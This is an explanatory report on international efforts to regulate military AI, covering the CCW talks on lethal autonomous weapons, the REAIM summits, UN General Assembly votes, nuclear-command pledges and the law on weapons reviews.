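# A global agreement on military AI: who has joined, who has not, and how compliance could be checked

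## What an agreement on military AI would cover and what law already applies

No treaty limits the military use of artificial intelligence. Governments have instead issued voluntary declarations, voted on United Nations resolutions and made a few pledges about nuclear weapons. The general law of armed conflict also applies, though most of it predates today's technology by decades. Military AI includes everything from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection and weapons, but negotiators have concentrated on weapons that attack without a person deciding on each attack. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to draft an instrument on those weapons during 2027 and 2028. The legal news service JURIST reported that they left open whether the text will be legally binding.

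### Three different subjects

An agreement could cover autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, or AI in nuclear command. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents call the lethal kind lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Israel's Iron Dome air defence system is an autonomous weapon already in use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, by the international lawyer Buchan (2026), describes how Iron Dome identifies an incoming projectile, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, works out when interception is safe given the falling debris, makes the final decision to fire and adjusts the interceptor in flight. Because Iron Dome shoots at rockets and not at people, drafters would have to decide whether a rule written for drones that hunt people should cover it. The Express Tribune (2026) reported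 in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them.

A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Buchan's examples are three Israeli systems used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023: Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets, and Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the suggestions, higher-level intelligence officers make the targeting decision, and in Lavender's case a further group decides when, where and how to attack. Where's Daddy?, which Israel often pairs with Lavender, tracks targets to their homes, and human operators decide whether and when to strike.

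Nuclear command is the chain of sensors, communications and people through which a government decides on and orders a nuclear strike. A government could use AI early in that chain, for instance to analyze satellite and radar signals and warn the head of state of incoming missiles. A person would still give the order, but might have only minutes to find out whether the software was wrong.

An agreement on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender. The UN description that JURIST cites applies to systems that engage targets without human intervention, and with Lavender several humans intervene. Under that description, an analyst's twenty-second review of a name counts as intervention just as a day-long review would. An army could even exempt a weapon by adding a button for an operator to press, unless the treaty also set a standard for how much judgement the operator must exercise. Drafters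 could write such a standard, or a separate rule for targeting software, but the mandate of November 2026 covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems.

### What joining commits a state to

The form of an agreement matters as much as its subject. Five forms are in play.

| Form | How a state joins | What joining commits it to |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | It ratifies or accedes | A legal duty to keep the treaty, apart from any reservation it has entered |
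| CCW protocol | It notifies its consent to that protocol | The same legal duty, for that protocol |
| Voluntary declaration | It endorses the text | A political undertaking, with no legal duty |
| General Assembly resolution | It votes in favour, or lets the text pass without a vote | In general nothing: the resolution is a recommendation |
| Bilateral pledge | Two governments announce it | A political promise to each other, unless they make it a treaty |

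A party to a treaty is a state that has ratified or acceded to it and is legally bound by it. An endorser is a state that has formally supported a voluntary declaration, which it can ignore without breaking the law. Voting for a resolution does not make a state either one. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the 164 states took on no legal duty by voting for it.

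General Assembly votes are easy to misread because the Assembly sometimes votes on the text of a treaty, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. A yes vote helps bring the treaty into existence, but the state still has to ratify it. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written by two officials of the UN disarmament office, points out that a state may join the consensus on a treaty text and then never join the treaty. Signing a treaty that requires ratification does not by itself make a state a party either.

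Voluntary texts are weaker than treaties, but governments still take them seriously. Russia distanced itself from a UN framework of voluntary guidelines on managing ammunition stocks. In a 2025 statement that Ebo and Prizeman reproduce, its delegates repeated that Russia did not consider itself bound by "any political or, even more so, legal obligations" under the framework. Russia would have had little reason to do this if it thought political commitments had no consequences.

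The binding form of agreement now under discussion is a protocol to the CCW, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). The convention contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in protocols annexed to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Governments adopted the laser protocol in 1995, before anyone had used the weapon, which makes it the obvious precedent for a ban on a new technology.

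States join each protocol separately, though a state entering the convention must accept at least two. In March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties* listed 128 parties to the convention, 111 to the laser protocol and 99 to the protocol on explosive remnants. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. The United States or Russia could therefore allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted without joining it.

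Two further provisions would limit what a protocol could achieve in war. Under Article 7, when one side in a conflict has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound toward one another. They are bound toward that side only if it also accepts and applies the protocol. Under Article 9, a party can withdraw with a year's notice, but a state at war when the year runs out stays bound until the conflict ends.

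The convention is also limited in scope. Article 8 allows new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons", which excludes nuclear command. A proposal on targeting software would first have to overcome the objection that software that only advises an officer is not a weapon.

### The veto and the consensus rule

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto the Council's substantive decisions, but that veto does not apply to treaty talks. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a conference that none of the five attended. The five could not block the treaty, but it does not bind them.

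Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons run on consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman define as the absence of any formal objection. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. But a single objection blocks a text, so each of the 128 parties, however small its army, has as much power to stop one as the United States. Some governments call this power a de facto veto.

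The consensus rule has little basis in the convention's text, which never uses the word "consensus" and provides only that a conference "may agree" on additional protocols. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer decisions back to that provision. The rule is explicit for the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of CCW states that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Under its mandate up to 2026, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, the group conducts its work and adopts its report by consensus.

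Parties can block procedure as well as substance. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that year's CCW meeting only if others accepted restrictions on observers, and that the delegates ended up meeting informally. Varella writes for a campaign group that opposes Russia's conduct, but a United Nations report describes similar trouble at one annual conference under the mines protocol, where the parties did not consider adopting their agenda because they lacked consensus.

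Supporters of a blocked text can take it to another forum. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. States frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN.

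### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever tool the attacker uses, so it covers attacks with AI weapons even without an AI treaty. Its central text is the United Nations' *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, and three of the protocol's rules matter most here.

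Distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military objectives. A commander may not release a drone that cannot distinguish soldiers from farmers in a place where both are present. Proportionality, in Article 51, forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker must compare these two unlike things in a particular situation, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether a person can do so before knowing what the weapon will find. Precautions, in Article 57, require the attacker to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns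 out to be unlawful, which is hard if nobody can recall the weapon.

The same rules govern an officer who acts on a list from Lavender. Australia declared on ratifying that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information available from all sources at the time, and Austria and Algeria made similar declarations. On that reading, an officer who trusted a wrong recommendation is not automatically in breach. That would depend on what else the officer knew and could feasibly have checked.

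Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council are party to Additional Protocol I. China joined in 1983, Russia (then the Soviet Union) in 1989, the United Kingdom in 1998 and France in 2001, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States signed in December 1977 but has never ratified. American forces are still bound by humanitarian law. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires states to respect that law and to ensure respect for it. This duty is also customary law, as Buchan notes, and so binds states that have not joined the protocol. The protocol offers less protection where nuclear weapons are concerned. Belgium, for example, declared on ratifying that the protocol broadened protection only where conventional weapons are used.

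In existing law, Article 36 of the protocol is the closest thing to a rule on new military technology. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can reject a weapon or attach conditions to its use. Buchan suggests that an AI system might be restricted to defensive use, restricted to stable and predictable surroundings, or kept under direct human control throughout.

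Article 36 is broader than the instrument now planned in one respect. Buchan argues that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are "means" of warfare because they feed directly into targeting, and that a party would therefore have to review such systems even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify. The argument seems sound on the article's wording, but it would have little effect on American systems, since the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

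Whether the United States has a legal duty to review its weapons is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the requirement arguably applies to every state, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. The US government reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 is customary law. State practice gives the US position some support, because more than 170 states are party to the protocol but, by a count that Buchan cites, fewer than twenty are known to conduct reviews.

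AI also makes the review itself harder. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network, software that learns patterns from data, behaves as it does, and Buchan warns that a good test record may then be "more luck than judgement". A system can fail in surroundings unlike its training data, and an enemy can disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. A system that keeps learning after deployment also gradually becomes different from the weapon that was reviewed. For this reason, Australia's official guide extends review across a weapon's whole service life, while Buchan would require a new review only after a material change.

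### Verification and enforcement

States carry out Article 36 reviews on themselves, usually in secret. Verification, by contrast, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an agreement, in a way that gives other states grounds for confidence. The CCW's eleven articles don't provide for inspectors, so a new protocol would have to do so if its parties wanted them.

Enforcement is how other states respond once they conclude that someone has broken the rules, such as by imposing sanctions or prosecuting those responsible. Additional Protocol I separates fact-finding from enforcement. Its Article 90 provides for a commission that can investigate one state's allegations against another, provided both have accepted its competence, as Australia did in 1992 and Argentina in 1996. The commission can establish what happened but cannot punish anyone. If states wanted the Security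 Council to act on the findings, a permanent member could veto coercive measures against itself, however strong the evidence.

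## Declarations, UN votes and nuclear pledges: what they say and who has joined

Every text on military AI that governments have agreed outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is voluntary, and nobody is responsible for checking whether states comply. The texts still show which governments are willing to endorse which promises. So far, none has had the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

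### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all kinds of military AI. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a short document for governments to endorse.

The Call to Action was issued in The Hague in February 2023. Its endorsers agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly and in line with international law, and they invited states to draw up national frameworks. *China, US and other nations want limits on military AI*, a news summary by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, counted 60 endorsers, including China and the United States. Britain and France also endorsed the text, but Russia, which the hosts had not invited, did not. The Call to Action contains no limit that an army could exceed, so the summary overstates the agreement when it opens by saying that nations had tentatively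 agreed to limit their use of autonomous weapons.

The Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit of September 2024, was more specific and included a passage on keeping human control and involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons. More than 60 countries endorsed it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Britain and France endorsed it. Russia again did not, and this time neither did China. The nuclear passage may have contributed to China's refusal, but it probably does not explain it by itself, because China made a similar promise jointly with the United States two months later.

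The third summit met at A Coruña in Spain on 4 and 5 February 2026 and produced Pathways to Action. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 had endorsed the document when the summit closed. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. Spain's Foreign Ministry now lists 45 in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Britain and France but not the United States, China or Russia. Pathways to Action is the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States has endorsed.

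Ten late endorsements brought the total to 45, about a quarter below the more than 60 in Seoul. The initial 35 had looked like a collapse. The list has become rather European, with 28 European states even without counting Armenia, Georgia and Türkiye. Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed endorser besides Britain and France. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members bordering Russia, did not endorse. Finland, Norway and Ukraine did, so the four absences do not show that governments near the front line are generally wary of restraint.

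Governments that endorse Pathways accept that military AI should rest on ethical principles and international law, and that national policy should keep people responsible for a system throughout its life. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that published its final report in September 2025, had also recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge among states. RSIS found none of these in Pathways. It says this is because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and states in general are wary of paying for new institutions.

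RSIS also attributes the drop in support to the summit's delay, during which US relations worsened with China and with Europe, where governments feared an American annexation of Greenland. Some observers blame competition from the UN General Assembly, which took up military AI in 2024, but RSIS disagrees because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's resolutions as well. Competition could still have reduced support, since a small foreign ministry may have time for only one forum. But it cannot explain the American absence, because the United States opposes the UN process too. The A Coruña summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

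### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, covered the launch. The State Department issued a revised version in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and France, but not China or Russia.

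The revised declaration contains ten measures, mostly about how a defence ministry should run its programmes. Endorsers agree, for example, to review whether their AI systems can comply with international law, to have senior officials oversee the high-consequence ones, and to train operators not to trust the software too readily. They should test each system for well-defined uses and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible engineering and management practices, and an army would have reasons to follow most of them even without the declaration.

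The declaration does not prohibit any weapon. A government could field a drone that finds and attacks people without further human action and still comply, provided that its lawyers had reviewed the drone, its engineers had tested it and someone could deactivate it. The declaration also does not cover nuclear command. The February 2023 version included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the State Department removed it before opening the declaration to other states.

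The Political Declaration's standing under the Trump administration is doubtful. In November 2025 the United States, in its *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution, described itself as the "gold standard" for the use of AI. Its delegates pointed out that the American military was the first to set a policy on autonomous weapons and to commit itself to ethical principles for using AI, and said they would welcome talks with other nations outside the UN. They did not mention the declaration, though it would have illustrated both American leadership and such talks. This suggests that the administration is not promoting it, although leaving it out of the statement does not amount to withdrawing the American endorsement. Three months later the United States refused to endorse Pathways, which also casts some doubt on its stated preference for talks outside the UN, because REAIM holds such talks.

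### General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons

UN members vote twice on a disarmament resolution. The First Committee, which includes every member, votes in October or November, and the full General Assembly votes again, usually in December. The totals differ, mostly because some delegations miss one of the votes. A small change in the totals from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that governments' opinions have changed, unless the list of opponents changes too.

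The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. In it, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. According to a United Nations account, the vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour. Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against. China, Israel, Iran, North Korea and four others abstained.

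The 2024 resolution went further by mandating talks in New York open to all UN members, only two-thirds of which are parties to the CCW. The committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a binding treaty. The United States again supported the text and Russia again opposed it. The talks took place, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, an account of 2025 by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes how the discussion spread that year from Geneva to New York.

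In 2025 the United States changed sides and voted against the resolution that the Assembly adopted that December, which called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The only other opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained again, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

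Russia and Belarus voted against in both 2023 and 2025, but the other opponents were mostly different. Israel and North Korea, which abstained in 2023, voted against in 2025. India, Mali and Niger no longer voted against, and India did not abstain either. The United States switched from support to opposition, but hardly any of its allies followed. Among the other NATO members, only Poland and Türkiye did not vote in favour, and both abstained.

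American opposition also made almost no difference to the total. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, records 152 votes in favour in the full Assembly in 2023 and 166 in 2024. In 2025 there were 164. Support in the committee fell to 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and rose to 163 in October 2026, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

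Opponents can force the Assembly to vote on single paragraphs, which lets a government record exactly what it dislikes. The Assembly held eleven such votes on the 2025 text, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a compilation by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The paragraph with the least support still passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions.

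Large majorities like this are easy to win, and the resolution leaves the work to the CCW, where either Russia or the United States can block a text on its own. CCW parties agreed in November 2026 to draft an instrument, but according to the headline of the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

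### General Assembly votes on military AI as a whole

The Netherlands and South Korea brought the broader subject of the REAIM summits to the General Assembly in 2024, with a resolution on AI in the military domain. It covers the decision-support systems that a rule on autonomous weapons would leave out. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution from the same sponsors by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain, France and China voted in favour. Russia, the United States, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against.

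The United States had voted for the 2024 text. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the two resolutions similar, so the change in the American vote resulted more from the change of government than from different wording. Klare, who writes for the Arms Control Association's journal, links the new vote to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI and to technology executives' view that even mild international controls would hold back their most advanced models.

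The General Assembly asked very little of states in its 2025 resolution. It urged them to pursue efforts at every level, from national to global, to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. It also decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, a three-day meeting that the UN's disarmament office would organize and summarize. The format was cheap at a time when the UN was short of cash. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) describes how the shortage forced delegations that autumn to think carefully about what their resolutions would cost.

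American delegates argued that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward a global regime with centralized control over the technology and over American soldiers. They said the administration would reject any attempt by the UN to assert control over AI. This is a far-fetched description of a three-day discussion, but the concern about later steps is less so, because supporters of UN resolutions do hope that repeated discussion will lead to rules. The autonomous weapons texts moved in two years from requesting governments' views to calling for the elements of an instrument.

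Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States had asked for votes on the text, and the Assembly voted separately on fourteen paragraphs. No paragraph drew more than four votes against. The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such meeting under UN auspices.

The Security Council has also discussed AI, in an open debate that South Korea convened in September 2025. About 80 states and observers took part, according to a UN transcript of the South Korean delegate's remarks to the First Committee. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Open debates consist of speeches, so the permanent members had no decision to veto.

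### Nuclear command

Governments have made their most definite promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, before a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control of these weapons. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to do the same. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly later quoted these words in a resolution. Russia has joined neither pledge.

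The Biden-Xi statement requires only that a person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Software could still do all the work leading up to that decision, from early warning to recommending a response. The Western pledge covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. On a natural reading, "informing" includes early warning, so a person must also be involved at that stage. This makes the Western pledge considerably stronger, because a president may have no time to check a warning.

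In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, sponsored by Mexico. The resolution makes the broadest demand of all, that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems themselves, including any that contain AI, until they eliminate nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming this.

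The concern behind the resolution is partly technical. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that developers have little real data to train or test such systems on, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An adversary could tamper with the training data to make the software ignore certain threats. Officers under pressure may defer to a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion, in which case they are formally in control but add little to the decision.

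The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents are nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained, so none of the nine voted in favour.

Most of the abstentions came from states under American nuclear protection. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) lists 44 abstentions in the committee vote, including Japan, South Korea and 29 NATO members. The other three NATO members voted against. But Australia, also an American ally, voted in favour.

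France, Britain and the United States objected in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their own pledge of human control. RSIS reports that Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did, and describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

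The Western explanation is unconvincing. A government that agrees with a demand but wants a sentence about benefits added would normally abstain, or vote in favour and record its complaint. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This fits the votes better, and it also fits the request for published policies, since these states disclose very little about their command systems. A more charitable reading is that "control and oversight" over entire systems might rule out useful automation that the Western pledge allows, though the three governments did not make that argument and the resolution defines neither term.

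They delivered their statement on 31 October 2025, nine months into President Trump's second term, and in it the United States called the 2022 pledge a "long-standing commitment". So the administration was still willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons, even though it had turned against the UN's work on military AI.

States without nuclear weapons continue to call for such weapons to be kept under human control. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did so on 4 December 2026, at the end of a conference in New York. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

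### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. Neither measure restricts what a military may build or use, although the channel could help the two sides sort out an accident before it became a confrontation.

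The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Thorbecke (December 2026) reports both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went furthest, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

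If Bessent's version is right, the agreement is wider than anything else the two governments have accepted, because it covers military decisions in general, while the 2024 pledge covers only nuclear ones. Its effect depends almost entirely on what "involved" means. If a person had to approve each attack, both countries would have agreed to give up autonomous weapons, and they are unlikely to have done that without writing it down. If an officer only had to switch the weapon on, the agreement would change nothing. The Chinese phrase is no easier to apply, since it does not single out military AI. In November 2024, by contrast, the two governments agreed on one sentence that both could stand by and that other states could quote back to them.

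### How the five permanent members have acted

The table shows the five permanent members' positions on the main texts. "For", "against" and "abstained" refer to votes in the full Assembly, except in 2023, when they refer to votes in the First Committee.

| Text | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western pledge on nuclear decisions (2022) | Not part of it | Made it | Not part of it | Made it | Made it |
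| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Issued it |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons (2023) | Abstained | For | Against | For | For |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear decisions (2024) | Made it | Not part of it | Not part of it | Not part of it | Made it |
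| Resolution on autonomous weapons (2025) | Abstained | For | Against | For | Against |
| Resolution on military AI (2025) | For | For | Against | For | Against |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Abstained | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

The table omits the 2026 talks because the two sides have published no common text. Russia has joined nothing in the table. Britain and France have taken the same positions throughout, supporting everything open to them except the nuclear resolution. The United States acted with them until the end of 2024 and has since differed from them on everything except nuclear weapons. China endorsed the vaguest of the summit documents and voted for the mildest of the resolutions, but has neither supported nor opposed the texts on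 autonomous weapons.

China's choices are consistent with the permanent members dropping out as texts become more demanding, but the American choices are not, since the United States rejected in 2025 much the same resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. A different administration could presumably reverse the American positions again, so they are a poor guide to what the United States would accept in 2028, when the CCW drafting is due to finish.

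The nuclear resolution is the only text in the table that no permanent member supported. Yet China, France, Britain and the United States have all promised human control over nuclear decisions in their own words, so they evidently accept some version of the principle. They would not accept the General Assembly demanding that they observe it and asking them to publish how they would do so.

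## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the mandate of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only treaty forum that includes all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and has discussed a binding rule on autonomous weapons. Its parties have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. For most of that time they have disagreed more about whether to negotiate a rule at all than about what it should contain, and they were still divided on whether to negotiate at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

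### The convention's record

The CCW's parties adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003, and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) correctly identifies it as the most recent protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past thirty years, which is wrong if taken literally.

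But Protocol V mostly covers the period after fighting ends. Its parties must clear or help clear unexploded shells and bombs, and record where they fired them, but they don't have to give up any weapon. CCW states last restricted the use of a weapon in May 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines and booby traps, seven months after banning blinding lasers. The claim is therefore correct, by about six months, if it refers to limits on what armies may use.

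States tried again in 2011, when a review conference considered a protocol on cluster munitions that the United States, Russia and China all supported. About fifty states rejected it as too weak, most of them because they had already accepted a complete ban under another treaty. The consensus rule therefore favours states that are content to end talks without an agreed text, and these are not always the largest military powers.

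### From informal meetings to a draft

In 2013 the parties asked the chair of their annual meeting to convene informal discussions among experts. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, these took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced them with the Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may attend and which first met in 2017.

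The talks' main early result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review new weapons for legality, consider the risk that terrorists acquire them or hackers interfere with them, and avoid describing the technology in human terms. Governments for and against a treaty could accept the list because it prohibits no weapon and doesn't specify how much control a person must have. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, and opponents of a treaty have since used it to argue against taking the subject to another forum.

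In December 2021, the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). This mandate gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate ambiguous and said it fell "shockingly short".

The next substantial change came in November 2023, when the parties asked the group to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines to work on the same draft, while each could still believe it was drafting the kind of text it preferred. It was also the group's first three-year mandate, according to its Dutch chair in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties had asked for a result before the end of 2025 if possible, but the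 group used all three years.

### The chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. At its second session in 2024 he put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented on it. He divided it into boxes, each on one part of a possible instrument, so that delegations could argue about, for example, the definition without reopening everything else (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

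The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no person intervening. A system must do all three to meet the definition. If a pilot picks out a tank and the missile only steers itself there, the missile falls outside the definition because a person selected the target. Targeting software such as Lavender also falls outside it.

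The rest of the draft followed a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use in accordance with humanitarian law, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate. For all other autonomous weapons, states would have to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In practice, a commander might have to limit the types of target and where and how long the weapon operates. A weapon that attacks only warships in a patch of open sea for an hour would need less supervision than one searching a town for vehicles.

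How much this would change depends on what the first tier bans. Weapons that nobody can use lawfully are already unlawful, so banning them mostly restates existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's summary of an informal meeting in January 2026, one delegation wanted the ban to cover unpredictable systems and any system that does not allow for meaningful human control, which would have been a new prohibition. Others complained that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

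None of the wording was final. The December version included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", and its definition still had a phrase about the convention's scope in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words not yet agreed.

Support for negotiating from the draft nevertheless grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 countries held that view. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the convention's 128.

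The parties' own annual meetings added little in the meantime. The November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### The expert group's report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report keeps a definition of the weapons and affirms that humanitarian law, and the prohibitions and regulations that follow from it, apply to them. It requires human judgement and control and describes how people exercise them. It also includes measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk throughout a weapon's life.

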